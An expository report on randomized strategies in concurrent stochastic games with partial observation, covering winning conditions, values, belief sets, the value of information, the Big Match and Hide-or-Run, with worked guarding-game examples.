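# Randomized strategies in concurrent games with partial observation

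## What is a concurrent game with partial observation?

A concurrent game with partial observation is a game of many rounds in which two players choose their moves at the same time, chance helps decide what happens next, and each player may see only part of the situation. The simplest case is a guarding game. Player 2 is inside a building with a left exit and a right exit, and secretly picks one to leave by while Player 1 picks one to guard. Player 1 catches Player 2 if they pick the same exit; otherwise Player 2 gets away.

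If the guard, Player 1, always stands at the left exit, Player 2 can escape through the right one. Choosing an exit by tossing a fair coin lets the guard catch Player 2 with probability 1/2, whatever Player 2 does. Player 2 can keep that probability from exceeding 1/2 by also tossing a fair coin. Throughout this report, we study what Player 1 can guarantee against Player 2, who wins exactly when Player 1 loses.

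Computer scientists use such games mainly to design controllers. Player 1 represents a program, Player 2 represents its environment, and a winning strategy for Player 1 is a program that does its job however the environment behaves. Concurrent stochastic games remain the standard model for this purpose, according to *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026). The games include partial observation because full observation is rarely possible in real systems. Doyen and Raskin point out in *Games with Imperfect Information* that the components of a system have internal states that other components cannot see.

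The model has roots in game theory and computer science. In game theory, Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953, where players see the state and all past moves. Mertens, Sorin and Zamir later extended the model to repeated games with signals, where players may see neither. In computer science, John Reif studied games of incomplete information from 1979 on. Controller synthesis, the automatic construction of a correct controller, became one of the main uses of games on graphs through the work of Ramadge and Wonham (1987) and Pnueli and Rosner (1989).

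### The formal model

The one-night guarding game ends before either player can become uncertain, so we extend it. A break-out now takes two nights. On the first, Player 2 picks an exit and starts on its lock. On the second, Player 2 finishes the lock, escapes with some loot, and returns the next night to begin again. Player 1 guards one exit each night. If Player 2 is working at that exit, Player 1 notices only half the time, because it is dark. If Player 2 is at the other exit, Player 1 notices nothing.

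The general definition, in the form that Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert (2018), in *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides*, use, has six ingredients:

- a finite set $K$ of states;
- finite sets $I$ and $J$ of actions, for Player 1 and Player 2;
- finite sets $C$ and $D$ of signals, again one for each player;
- a transition function $p$.

When the state is $k$ and the players choose actions $i$ and $j$, $p(c, d, l \mid k, i, j)$ is the probability that Player 1 receives signal $c$, Player 2 receives signal $d$ and the new state is $l$. Each player receives only their own signal. Because the signals are drawn jointly with the new state, a signal can reveal that state exactly, give partial information about it, or be independent of it.

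The states of the guarding game are *start*, *left*, *right* and *caught*. In *left* and *right*, Player 2 is halfway through the corresponding lock. Both players have the actions L and R.

| State | Player 1 guards | Player 2 picks | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | L | L | caught with probability 1/2, left with probability 1/2 |
| start | L | R | right |
| left | L | either (no effect) | caught with probability 1/2, start with probability 1/2 |
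| left | R | either (no effect) | start |

The remaining rows are mirror images, and *caught* is permanent. Player 1's signal is "caught" or "nothing". Player 2 also learns each night which exit Player 1 guarded. One entry of the transition function is $p(\text{nothing}, \text{guard at L}, \text{right} \mid \text{start}, L, R) = 1$.

Both players know $p$ and the probabilities of the possible starting states, so they know the rules, though they may not know how play has unfolded. Each also remembers their own actions and signals. *On Values of Repeated Games with Signals* (Gimbert, Renault and colleagues, 2016) uses a slightly larger model, in which the players receive a signal before their first move and every round yields a reward between 0 and 1.

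Much of the computer science literature uses a simpler version without separate signals. *Qualitative Concurrent Stochastic Games with Imperfect Information* (Gripon and Serre, 2009) gives each player an equivalence relation over the states, and the player sees only the class of the current state. Doyen and Raskin give an example with three coins on a table, where Player 1 learns how many show heads but not which ones. The eight configurations fall into four classes, one of which contains the three configurations with two heads. This version is no less general, because a game with signals can be turned into one with classes by recording the latest pair of signals in the state and grouping all states with the same signal $c$ into one class for Player 1.

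### Strategies and the probability of a play

A strategy for Player 1 is a function $\sigma$ that maps every finite sequence of Player 1's past actions and signals to a probability distribution over $I$. Player 2's strategies $\tau$ have the same form. Partial observation enters the mathematics only through this dependence on actions and signals. If two plays have produced the same actions and signals for Player 1, $\sigma$ must respond to both in the same way, even if the hidden states differ. A strategy is pure if it always puts probability 1 on a single action. The strategies defined here are behavioural because they make a new random draw at each move, which is only one way to randomize.

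The definition does not limit how much a player remembers. A finite-memory strategy is one that a machine with finitely many internal states can carry out. The machine's current state determines the distribution over actions, and the state updates when the next signal arrives. A strategy that needs only one state is memoryless.

Once both strategies are fixed, every finite play has a definite probability. Each round contributes three factors, one from Player 1's strategy, one from Player 2's and one from the transition function:

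$$\sigma(\text{what Player 1 has seen})(i)\;\cdot\;\tau(\text{what Player 2 has seen})(j)\;\cdot\;p(c,d,l \mid k,i,j).$$

Suppose each player tosses a fair coin to choose an exit on the first night. If nothing happens, Player 1 switches to the other exit on the second night with probability 2/3, while Player 2 repeats the same action, which has no effect that night. The probability that Player 1 guards the left exit, Player 2 starts on the right one, and Player 1 then switches and makes the catch is the product of a factor of $\frac12 \cdot \frac12 \cdot 1 = \frac14$ for the first night and $\frac23 \cdot 1 \cdot \frac12 = \frac13$ for the second, which is $\frac1{12}$.

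An infinite play usually has probability zero, so multiplying probabilities along a play is not enough to determine how likely Player 1 is to win. Gripon and Serre use the standard method, which assigns the probability of each finite play to the set of all infinite plays that begin with it. A theorem of Carathéodory then extends these probabilities uniquely to every event that matters here.

### What counts as winning

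An objective is the set of infinite plays that Player 1 wins. A reachability objective requires the play to visit a target state at least once, as when the guard wants to catch Player 2. A safety objective requires the play never to visit a forbidden state. If one player has a reachability objective, the opponent has the safety objective of avoiding the target states. A Büchi objective requires infinitely many visits to a given set of states, and a co-Büchi objective allows only finitely many. If one player has a Büchi objective, the opponent has a co-Büchi objective.

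Büchi and co-Büchi objectives are both special cases of the parity objective. In a parity objective, each state has a whole number called its priority, and Player 1 wins if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. The Büchi objective gives priority 0 to the target states and 1 to all others. The co-Büchi objective gives priority 1 to the states that Player 1 may visit only finitely often and 2 to all others.

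*Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2011) defines three ways a strategy can win against every strategy of the opponent. A strategy is sure winning if every play that can occur under it satisfies the objective, almost-sure winning if the objective holds with probability 1, and positive winning if it holds with probability above 0.

The two-night guarding game shows how the first sense differs from the second. If Player 1 tosses a fair coin every night to choose an exit, Player 1 stands at the correct exit half the time and notices Player 2 in half of those cases. Player 1 therefore catches Player 2 with probability 1/4 each night, whatever Player 2 does. The probability that Player 2 is still at large after 20 nights is $(3/4)^{20}$, about 0.3%, and it tends to zero as the game continues, so Player 1 wins almost surely. Player 1 does not win surely, because Player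 1 could stand at the wrong exit every night, although this has probability zero.

For safety objectives this difference disappears. A play that violates the objective reaches a forbidden state after finitely many rounds, and any finite play that can occur has positive probability. A strategy that avoids the forbidden states with probability 1 therefore avoids them in every play.

### Value, and why positive winning says little about it

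The value measures how much a player can guarantee. For each strategy $\sigma$, take the lowest winning probability to which Player 2 can push it, and then look for the $\sigma$ that makes this worst case as good as possible. Do the same from Player 2's side. The game has a value if the two numbers agree:

$$\sup_\sigma \inf_\tau \Pr\nolimits_{\sigma,\tau}(\text{Player 1 wins}) \;=\; \inf_\tau \sup_\sigma \Pr\nolimits_{\sigma,\tau}(\text{Player 1 wins}).$$

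In the one-night game, both sides equal 1/2. In other games, a player may be able to get as close to the value as they like without reaching it. Gimbert and colleagues show that under partial observation, the two sides differ for some objectives.

A player who wins positively can still have value zero. Their probability of winning is above 0 against every opposing strategy, but it can vary with that strategy and come arbitrarily close to 0.

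Suppose Player 2 is in a building with one exit, and Player 1 has a net that works only once. Each night, Player 2 stays or runs, and Player 1 holds the net or drops it. If Player 2 runs as Player 1 drops the net, Player 2 is caught for good. If Player 2 runs while Player 1 holds the net, Player 2 escapes. If Player 1 drops the net while Player 2 stays, the net is used up and Player 2 escapes afterward. If Player 2 stays and Player 1 holds the net, the game continues the next night. Player 1 has a safety objective, which is to keep Player 2 from ever escaping.

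Suppose Player 1 drops the net on night $n$ with probability $1/(2^n + 2)$, provided that both players have waited so far. If Player 2 never runs, the net first falls on night $n$ with probability $1/2^{n+1}$ and never falls with probability 1/2, so Player 1 wins with probability 1/2. If Player 2 runs on night $n$, Player 1 wins with probability $1/2^{n+1}$. If Player 2 randomizes, Player 1's probability of winning is an average of these positive numbers, so it is also positive, and the strategy wins positively.

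The value is nevertheless 0. If Player 2 runs on night 9, Player 1 wins with probability 1/1,024, and if Player 2 waits until night 19, the probability is about one in a million. No other strategy gives Player 1 a better guarantee. The probabilities that the net first falls on each night add up to at most 1, so they must approach 0, and Player 2 can make Player 1's chance of winning as small as desired by running late enough. Player 2 can do this without knowing Player 1's strategy, because running on a night drawn uniformly at random from the first $N$ limits Player 1's chance to at most $1/N$.

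If Player 1 has a positively winning strategy in a reachability game, the value of the game is positive. Bertrand and colleagues warn in general terms that the existence of such a strategy doesn't determine whether the value is zero, but their own proof shows that this warning is too strong for reachability. Whenever Player 1 can win positively, choosing among all actions with equal probability achieves this within a fixed number of rounds. Player 2 has only finitely many pure strategies over that many rounds. Even the worst of these for Player 1 leaves a positive probability of winning, and the value is at least that probability. A positively winning strategy can coexist with a value of zero for objectives like safety, where Player 1 has to avoid unsafe states forever.

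### Belief sets and belief distributions

If Player 1 guards the left exit and notices nothing, Player 2 may have been there in the dark or at the right exit. Player 1's belief set, the set of states that are possible given what Player 1 has seen, is therefore {left, right}.

A player can update a belief set round by round. If the current set is $L$ and Player 1 receives the signal $c$, the new set is

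$$\mathcal{B}_1(L, c) = \{\, k \in K \mid p(c, d, k \mid l, i, j) > 0 \text{ for some } l \in L,\ d \in D,\ j \in J \,\},$$

where $i$ is the action that Player 1 has just played. In words, start from every state that was possible, let Player 2 do anything at all, and keep the results that fit the signal. If Player 1 guards the right exit on the second night and again notices nothing, the set {left, right} becomes {start}. Gripon and Serre call the same object the player's knowledge.

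Belief sets are crude because they ignore probabilities. Even if the guard noticed Player 2 in 999 cases out of 1,000, the belief set after a quiet first night at the left exit would still be {left, right}. But belief sets do not depend on Player 2's strategy, and there are only finitely many of them, at most $2^{|K|}$. Many algorithms for these games use belief sets because a machine can keep track of them.

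A belief distribution keeps the probabilities. Suppose Player 2 picks each exit with probability 1/2 and Player 1 guards the left one. Bayes' rule compares the two ways in which nothing can happen. Player 2 is at the left exit and escapes notice with probability $\frac12 \cdot \frac12 = \frac14$. Player 2 is at the right exit, where nobody is looking, with probability $\frac12 \cdot 1 = \frac12$. Dividing each number by their sum, 3/4, gives

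$$\Pr(\text{left} \mid \text{nothing}) = \tfrac13, \qquad \Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{nothing}) = \tfrac23.$$

The guard should now move to the right exit, a conclusion that the belief set alone could not support.

But the calculation used Player 2's strategy, which Player 1 does not normally know. If Player 2 chooses the left exit with probability 4/5, the two products become 2/5 and 1/5, and the resulting probabilities reverse to 2/3 and 1/3, so the guard should stay put.

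The difficulty disappears when both players receive the same signals and these include the actions, because both can then compute the probability of each state without guessing anyone's strategy. Their common belief distribution can be treated as the state of a new game in which both players see everything, an idea Gimbert and colleagues trace to Kohlberg and Zamir. When both players have private signals, the same approach requires a much larger state space, because Player 1 has beliefs about the state, beliefs about Player 2's beliefs, and so on without end. These infinite hierarchies make up the universal belief space of Mertens, Sorin and Zamir, which *A Tauberian theorem for nonexpansive operators and applications to zero-sum stochastic games* (2015) uses for games of this kind.

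### Who sees what, and what it costs to compute

A game is one-sided if one of the players sees everything. The two-night guarding game is one-sided because Player 2 knows which lock is half open and learns where the guard stood. If Player 2 did not learn where the guard stood, the game would be two-sided. Player 2 would still know the state, but would not know which exit Player 1 has reason to suspect. The extreme case of partial observation is a blind player, whose signals carry no information about the state.

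One-sided games are useful even when the real situation is two-sided. Chatterjee and Doyen observe that if Player 1 has a strategy that wins against an opponent who sees everything, Player 1 also wins when the opponent sees less. And if Player 1 cannot win even with perfect observation, Player 1 cannot win with partial observation either. An all-seeing opponent is often the natural assumption for a controller that has to withstand any environment, but it can be too pessimistic elsewhere. The journal version of their *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* gives the example of protocols for the fair exchange of digital signatures, where every process has private variables that the others cannot read.

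If Player 2 has only one action, the game is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. For example, a guard facing a thief who is known to toss a fair coin has a POMDP to solve, and can compute belief distributions. Player 2 also faces a POMDP once Player 1 commits to a finite-memory strategy. Pure strategies do as well as randomized ones in a POMDP, so Player 1's strategy needs to be tested only against pure strategies of Player 2.

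Complexity theory measures how hard it is to tell whether Player 1 can win by comparing an algorithm's running time with the length $n$ of its input, here the written description of the game. EXPTIME is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in time $2^{q(n)}$, where $q$ is a polynomial, and for 2EXPTIME the bound is $2^{2^{q(n)}}$. Chatterjee and Doyen cite the standard results for almost-sure reachability when players can see their own actions. The problem is EXPTIME-complete if only Player 1 has partial observation, and 2EXPTIME-complete if both players do. *Qualitative Determinacy and Decidability of Stochastic Games with Signals* also treats safety, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, and the complexity again ranges from EXPTIME to 2EXPTIME, with matching lower bounds. Some memory requirements are non-elementary, which means that they grow faster than any tower of exponentials of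 fixed height.

A problem is EXPTIME-complete if it belongs to EXPTIME and every other problem in EXPTIME can be translated into it in polynomial time. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so an EXPTIME-complete problem can't have one either. The hardness of NP-complete problems, by contrast, depends on the unproved conjecture that P differs from NP. EXPTIME-completeness still describes only the worst case. A game with 50 states has more than $10^{15}$ possible belief sets, but only a few of them may arise in play. In the guarding game, for example, Player 1's belief set is always {start}, {left, right} or {caught}.

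## How much can missing information cost a player?

Player 2 secretly sets a bit to 0 or 1, and Player 1 gets one guess. Before guessing, Player 1 may see the bit, see nothing, or receive noisy signals. Whether the bit is 0 or 1, each signal independently matches it with probability 0.8.

| What Player 1 sees | Value |
|---|---|
| The bit | 1 |
| Three signals | 0.896 |
| One signal | 0.8 |
| Nothing | 0.5 |

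To prove each value, we show that Player 1 can guarantee it and cannot guarantee more. If Player 1 sees the bit, they can always guess right, so the value is 1, the highest possible probability. If they see nothing, each player can secure 1/2 by flipping a fair coin, so the value is 1/2, as in the one-night guarding game.

With one signal, Player 1 can guess the value it shows and win with probability 0.8. If the bit comes from a fair coin flip, that value is correct with probability 0.8 by Bayes' rule, so no other guess does better.

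With three signals, Player 1 can guess the majority value. All three signals are right with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$ and exactly two with probability $3 \cdot 0.8^2 \cdot 0.2 = 0.384$, so the guess is right with probability 0.896. If Player 2 tosses a fair coin, the majority value is correct with probability 0.985 when the signals are unanimous and 0.8 when they split. It is the likelier value in both cases, so again no other way of guessing does better.

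Now suppose Player 2 sets $n$ new bits, Player 1 gets one signal for each, and Player 1 wins only by guessing every bit correctly. If Player 1 always guesses the bit the signal shows, each guess is right with probability 0.8 regardless of what happened before, so Player 1 wins with probability $0.8^n$. No strategy does better if Player 2 tosses a new coin for each bit, because nothing Player 1 remembers helps with the next one. The value $0.8^n$ is about 11% for 10 bits and one in 70,000 for 50. With three signals per bit, the 50-bit value would still be only about 0.4%.

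Yet Player 1 wins positively for every $n$, even with no signals, because $n$ coin-toss guesses are all correct with probability $2^{-n}$. A designer who checked only for positive winning would see no difference between a controller with perfect sensors and one with none.

The losses build up because Player 1 has to be right every time. If Player 1 can keep guessing indefinitely and needs only one run of $n$ right guesses, they win almost surely even without signals, and the missing information only delays the win. For a run of 10, guessing by coin toss takes 2,046 bits on average, while repeating the signals takes about 42.

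### Current moves, past moves and the state

Player 1 may not know what Player 2 is doing now, what Player 2 did earlier, or what state the game is in. Any one of these gaps can leave Player 1 worse off, even if Player 1 knows the other two.

In a concurrent game, neither player can see the other's current move before choosing their own. In the one-night guarding game, neither player has any private information beforehand, yet Player 1 still makes the catch only half the time. The value would be 1 if Player 1 could see Player 2's exit before choosing, and 0 if Player 2 could see the guard's position first.

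The bit game without signals is the same game, since it does not matter whether Player 2 sets the bit at the moment of the guess or earlier, out of sight. *Randomness for Free* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) generalizes this by replacing a simultaneous move with two moves in turn, where the player who moves second cannot see the first move. Simultaneous moves therefore add nothing to a model that already has partial observation.

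Setting the bit with a fair coin isolates the effect of the hidden state, since Player 2 then has no moves to hide. All the values in the table stay the same because a fair coin was already Player 2's best choice.

Past moves can be worth seeing even if they have no effect on the current state. The standard example is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. In each round, Player 2 chooses a bit and Player 1 guesses it at the same time. Player 1 scores 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, and wants a high long-run average score. The first time Player 1 guesses 1, play stops and that round's score repeats forever. Both players always know whether play has stopped, so they always know the state.

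Player 2 can hold the average to 1/2 by tossing coins. If Player 1 sees the past bits, they can guarantee any average below 1/2, as Blackwell and Ferguson proved in 1968. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, presents a strategy that does this. Let $m$ be the number of 0s so far minus the number of 1s, and fix a large number $M$. Player 1 guesses 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{(m+M+1)^2}.$$

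After many 0s, Player 1 has scored well by guessing 0 and has little reason to risk stopping. Player 1 becomes more willing to stop after many 1s, which have left Player 1 with a bad score but exposed Player 2 to a high risk of losing forever.

If Player 1 cannot see the past bits, their guesses can depend only on the round number, and Renault notes that no such strategy guarantees a positive average. Player 2 can counter any such strategy by setting 0 until a first guess of 1 in any later round is very unlikely, and setting 1 from then on. If Player 1 guesses 1 before the switch, the guess is wrong and the score is 0 forever. If Player 1 never guesses 1, every guess after the switch is wrong. Player 1 benefits only if their first guess of 1 comes after the switch, and Player 2 can make that as unlikely as they like.

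Player 2 has to know Player 1's strategy to time the switch. No single strategy of Player 2 keeps the payoff below 1/2 against every strategy of Player 1. If Player 2's strategy ever sets a 1 with probability at least 1/2, Player 1 can wait for that round and guess 1. Otherwise, Player 1 can guess 0 forever. Player 1 can therefore guarantee no more than 0, while Player 2 can't guarantee to keep the payoff below 1/2, so the Big Match without signals has no value. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2002) mention this as a standard example in *Stochastic Games with Imperfect Monitoring*.

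Even when past play is visible, the figure of 1/2 depends on how the long-run average is taken. *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges* (2026) considers averaging rules that give the same result no matter which round the count starts from. No single strategy guarantees Player 1 a positive payoff under all of these rules.

### Can extra information hurt?

Suppose Player 1 gets an extra private signal, and nothing else about the game changes. Player 1 can ignore the signal, so every old strategy is still available. Player 2 has the same strategies as before, and each old strategy of Player 1 wins against each of them with the same probability as before. If $\Sigma$ is Player 1's old set of strategies and $\Sigma'$ the new, larger one, then

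$$\sup_{\sigma \in \Sigma'} \inf_\tau \Pr\nolimits_{\sigma,\tau}(\text{Player 1 wins}) \;\ge\; \sup_{\sigma \in \Sigma} \inf_\tau \Pr\nolimits_{\sigma,\tau}(\text{Player 1 wins}).$$

Likewise, if Player 1 can win almost surely or with positive probability without the extra information, Player 1 can still do so with it, although a strategy that uses the information may need far more memory. This holds even if Player 2 finds out about the signal and changes strategy, because the worst case already includes every strategy available to Player 2.

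*Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) warns that this argument from ignoring information does not work in games, and reaches the same conclusion geometrically. The warning is right for equilibria, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. A new signal to Player 1 can change Player 2's equilibrium strategy, so a proof cannot hold that strategy fixed while Player 1 ignores the signal. The argument does work for guarantees, because a guarantee must hold against every strategy of Player 2.

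Outside zero-sum games, extra information can hurt a player. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) gives an example from Bassan and colleagues. Player 1 guesses aloud whether a card is red or black, and then Player 2 guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise, the player who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

If neither player has seen the card, Player 2 names the opposite colour to Player 1 and each gets $3 on average. If both have seen it, both name the true colour and get $2. Player 1 also does worse than $3 when only they have seen the card, because Player 2 expects them to name the true colour and copies it. But Player 1 was only ever guaranteed $2, since Player 2 could always have copied. Player 1 loses only the extra dollar that came from Player 2's self-interest.

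In a zero-sum game, information can still hurt Player 1 if Player 2 receives it too. *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) has an example that fits the guarding game. At the left exit, a guard always catches Player 2. At the right exit, the guard succeeds only if the lamp there works, which a fair coin decides before play.

| Who knows whether the lamp works | Value | Player 1's best strategy | Player 2's best strategy |
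|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/3 | Left with probability 1/3 | Left with probability 1/3 |
| Only Player 1 | 1/2 | Right if it works, left if not | Always right |
| Only Player 2 | 1/4 | Fair coin | Fair coin if it works, right if not |
| Both | 1/4 | Fair coin | Fair coin if it works, right if not |

A public announcement about the lamp lowers Player 1's chance of winning from 1/3 to 1/4, because Player 2 gains more from the announcement than Player 1 does. Telling only Player 1 would have raised that chance to 1/2.

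The only general rule for the value of private information in a single game is that finer information never lowers it. Lehrer and Rosenberg prove that if we assign a value to everything Player 1 might learn, and the assignment obeys this rule, some zero-sum game has exactly those values. A later signal can therefore add more than an earlier one. In the bit game, a second signal adds nothing because Player 1 can only guess when the two disagree, which gives $0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.8$, the same as with one signal. A third signal adds 0.096.

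Diminishing returns do appear when signals are measured by the most they can be worth in any game, the measure used in *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault, 2021). In one-shot games where a fair coin sets the bit and Player 1's payoff is her probability of winning, one signal that matches the bit with probability 0.8 can raise the value by at most 0.3. Without the signal, she can toss a coin and treat the result as the signal. The toss matches the bit with probability 0.5, so this substitution lowers her probability of winning by at most 0.3. In the guessing game, the loss is exactly 0.3.

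Gensbittel and colleagues show that this maximum cannot rise when Player 1 already has another independent signal. For a second signal, the maximum falls to 0.096. Player 1 gains this much when they can either guess or take a lottery ticket that wins with probability 0.8. They guess when the signals agree and take the ticket when they don't, so they win with probability $0.64 + 0.32 \cdot 0.8 = 0.896$.

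### Bounds from one-sided games

Extra strategies also explain why one-sided games bound two-sided ones. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that if Player 2 can see the state and all past play, including Player 1's signals, Player 2 has more strategies while Player 1 has the same ones. Player 1 can therefore guarantee no more than before, and possibly less.

If Player 1 gets the full information instead, it may rise but cannot fall. Together,

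$$\text{Player 2 fully informed} \;\le\; \text{two-sided game} \;\le\; \text{Player 1 fully informed}.$$

If the lower and upper bounds are equal, they give the value of the two-sided game. In the lamp game with neither player informed, the bounds are 1/4 and 1/2, and the value is 1/3.

The gap between a game's value with full information and its actual value can be almost as wide as possible. In the 50-bit game, Player 1 would win every time with full information, but with one signal per bit the value is one in 70,000. The lower bound, which assumes an all-seeing opponent, can be just as far off, and it is a poor estimate whenever Player 1's success depends on keeping a secret. If Player 1 sets the 50 bits and Player 2, who sees nothing, can escape only by guessing them all, Player 1 wins with probability $1 - 2^{-50}$, but an opponent who saw each bit before guessing would always escape.

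If Player 1 has no useful secret, the lower bound can be exact. In the original bit game, learning the signals would not help Player 2, because Player 1 wins with probability 0.8 against any opponent by repeating them. *On the MaxMin Value of Stochastic Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2001), which builds on work by Coulomb, covers a more general case, in which both players always see the state and only past moves are hidden. The long-run average that Player 1 can guarantee then does not depend on what else Player 2 sees, because against a given strategy of Player 1, Player 2 can work out the probabilities of Player 1's next move from the states alone. In the Big Match, an extreme case, Player 2 needed only to count rounds. The 2001 paper proves the full result for games with a single state that play can leave, and the 2002 paper extends it to all games of this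 kind.

The upper bound is exact for positive winning with a reachability objective, because uniform random play is enough for Player 1 and requires no information. Player 2's information still matters. For example, if Player 2 must name a secret bit correctly to keep play away from the target, they never fail when they can see the bit but fail with positive probability when they have to guess.

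## When must a player randomize?

An opponent can exploit a player whose next move is predictable. Carayol, Löding and Serre (2018), in *Pure Strategies in Imperfect Information Stochastic Games*, illustrate this with a small matching game. In each round, both players choose action a or b at the same time. If the actions differ, the play reaches the target and Player 1 wins. Otherwise, they play another round. Both players always know the state.

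Player 1 cannot guarantee any chance of winning with a pure strategy. Player 1 sees the same thing in every round until the game ends, so a pure strategy is a fixed sequence of actions, and Player 2 can match it forever by playing the same sequence. Player 2 has no winning pure strategy either, because Player 1 can beat any fixed sequence by starting with the other action. If both players had to use pure strategies, Player 1 could guarantee only a winning probability of 0 and Player 2 could not hold it below 1, so the game would have no value.

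If Player 1 chooses an action by tossing a fair coin in each round, the two players' actions differ with probability 1/2 whatever Player 2 does. The probability that the game is still going halves with each round, falling to about one in a million after 20 rounds, so Player 1 wins almost surely.

A player may also need to randomize when players move in turn. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, Player 2 picks one of two states that look alike to Player 1, and each state requires a different action from Player 1. Player 1 has no winning pure strategy but can win almost surely by tossing a coin to choose the action.

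Randomness never helps Player 1 to win surely. If a randomized strategy wins every play that can occur, Player 1 can replace each random draw with one fixed action that the draw might have produced. Every play that can still occur could also occur before, so Player 1 still wins. Almost-sure winning with a safety objective does not need randomness either, because it is the same as sure winning.

### Hide-or-Run

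Player 1 can use the same probabilities in every round of the matching game, but must keep changing them forever in Hide-or-Run. Hide-or-Run is the usual name for the net game from the first section, with a snowball in place of the net. Player 2 hides or runs, and Player 1 waits or throws their only snowball. Player 1 loses if they wait while Player 2 runs or throw while Player 2 hides, because Player 2 then gets home.

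Carayol and colleagues, who also build an undecidability proof on this game, let Player 1 wait in round $i$ with probability $1 - 1/(i+1)^2$. If Player 2 hides forever, Player 1 wins by never throwing. The probability of waiting through the first $m$ rounds is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{m}\left(1-\frac{1}{(i+1)^2}\right)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{i}{i+1}\cdot\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{i+2}{i+1}=\frac{1}{m+1}\cdot\frac{m+2}{2}.$$

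This tends to 1/2 as $m$ grows, so Player 1 wins with probability 1/2.

If Player 2 runs in round $i$, Player 1 has to wait for $i-1$ rounds and then throw. Setting $m = i-1$ in the formula gives a probability of $(i+1)/(2i)$ for the waiting, so Player 1 wins with probability

$$\frac{i+1}{2i}\cdot\frac{1}{(i+1)^2}=\frac{1}{2i(i+1)}.$$

This is 1/4 in round 1, 1/180 in round 9 and 1/19,800 in round 99. Like the strategy for the net game, this one wins positively but does not guarantee any fixed positive probability of winning. Its chances fall more slowly, however, as Player 2 waits longer to run.

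A positively winning strategy must give Player 1 a positive chance of throwing in every round, because Player 2 can run in any round when Player 1 is certain to wait. It must also give Player 1 a positive chance of never throwing, because Player 2 can hide forever if Player 1 is certain to throw eventually.

A finite machine cannot keep this balance if only its actions are random, meaning that its initial memory state is fixed and its memory updates are deterministic. As long as the game continues, Player 1 sees the same thing in every round, so the machine runs through a fixed sequence of memory states. If the machine throws with probability 0 in one of these states, Player 2 runs in that round and gets home. Otherwise, let $q > 0$ be the smallest of the finitely many throwing probabilities. Player 1 still has the snowball after $m$ rounds with probability at most $(1-q)^m$, which tends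 to 0, so Player 2 wins almost surely by hiding forever.

Cristau, David and Horn (2010), in *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?*, solve the problem with two memory states called Never and Eventually. Before play, Player 1 picks one with a fair coin and never switches. In Never, Player 1 always waits. In Eventually, Player 1 throws with probability 1/2 in each round. Player 1 then wins with probability 1/2 if Player 2 hides forever, and with probability $1/2^{i+1}$ if Player 2 runs in round $i$.

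The same behaviour is possible without the initial coin toss, but only with infinite memory. After $k$ rounds of waiting, Bayes' rule gives the probability that Player 1 is in Eventually:

$$\frac{\frac12\cdot 2^{-k}}{\frac12\cdot 2^{-k}+\frac12}=\frac{1}{2^k+1}.$$

Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, calculate that player 1 throws next with half this probability, $1/(2^{k+1}+2)$. In round $n = k+1$ this is $1/(2^n+2)$, exactly the probability used by the strategy for the net game. A machine that draws afresh in each round has to count the rounds to compute this probability, while the two-state machine only has to store the result of one coin toss.

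Cristau and colleagues show that in every finite concurrent safety game where both players see the state, two memory states are enough for Player 1 to win with positive probability whenever that is possible. They rank the states by how good they are for Player 1 and give each one a safe action. Player 1 always plays the safe action in one memory state and picks any action with equal probability in the other, choosing a new memory state by coin toss whenever the rank changes. The safe actions keep Player 1 from dropping to a lower rank as long as Player 2 never takes a risk. If Player 2 does take one, Player 1 may have been picking actions at random all along, and may move to a higher rank.

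Player 2 has a much easier task in Hide-or-Run. Running with probability $\varepsilon$ in each round gets Player 2 home with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Player 1's throw hits with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and if Player 1 never throws, Player 2 still gets home with probability 1. This strategy needs no memory.

### Four kinds of strategy

The two-state strategy randomizes both before and during play. Strategies differ in when they do this:

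- A pure strategy never randomizes.
- A behavioural strategy makes a new random draw at each move.
- A mixed strategy draws a pure strategy before play and then follows it.
- A general strategy draws a behavioural strategy before play and then follows it, so it can randomize at both times.

Cristau and colleagues compare the IPv6 procedure for generating a network address to a mixed strategy, because it draws a random number only at the start. They compare the secure shell protocol to a general strategy, because it generates a new random key every hour or gigabyte of data.

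Kuhn's theorem states that behavioural and mixed strategies are equally powerful if players have perfect recall, meaning they remember everything they have seen and done. For every strategy of one kind, a strategy of the other kind produces the same probabilities against every opponent. Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, traces the theorem from Kuhn's finite games to Aumann's extension to infinite ones, and credits Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert with adding general strategies to the equivalence.

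To turn a behavioural strategy into a mixed one, Player 1 makes all the random draws in advance. Suppose there are two actions, L and R, and the behavioural strategy $\sigma$ plays L with probability $\sigma(h)(L)$ after Player 1 sees $h$. Before play, Player 1 draws a number $x_n$ between 0 and 1 for each round $n$, then plays L in round $n$ if $x_n \le \sigma(h)(L)$ and R otherwise. Once Player 1 has drawn the numbers, this strategy is pure.

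For the other direction, let $P$ be the distribution over pure strategies that the mixed strategy uses. The behavioural strategy plays action $a$ after $h$ with probability

$$\frac{P(\text{pure strategies that fit } h \text{ and play } a \text{ next})}{P(\text{pure strategies that fit } h)}.$$

Suppose a guard tosses a coin before the first night and then stands at the same exit forever. In the behavioural version, the guard tosses the coin on the first night. If the guard stood at the left exit that night, the only pure strategy consistent with that choice is "always left", so the formula gives probability 1 to staying there. The conversion works only because the guard remembers which exit they chose.

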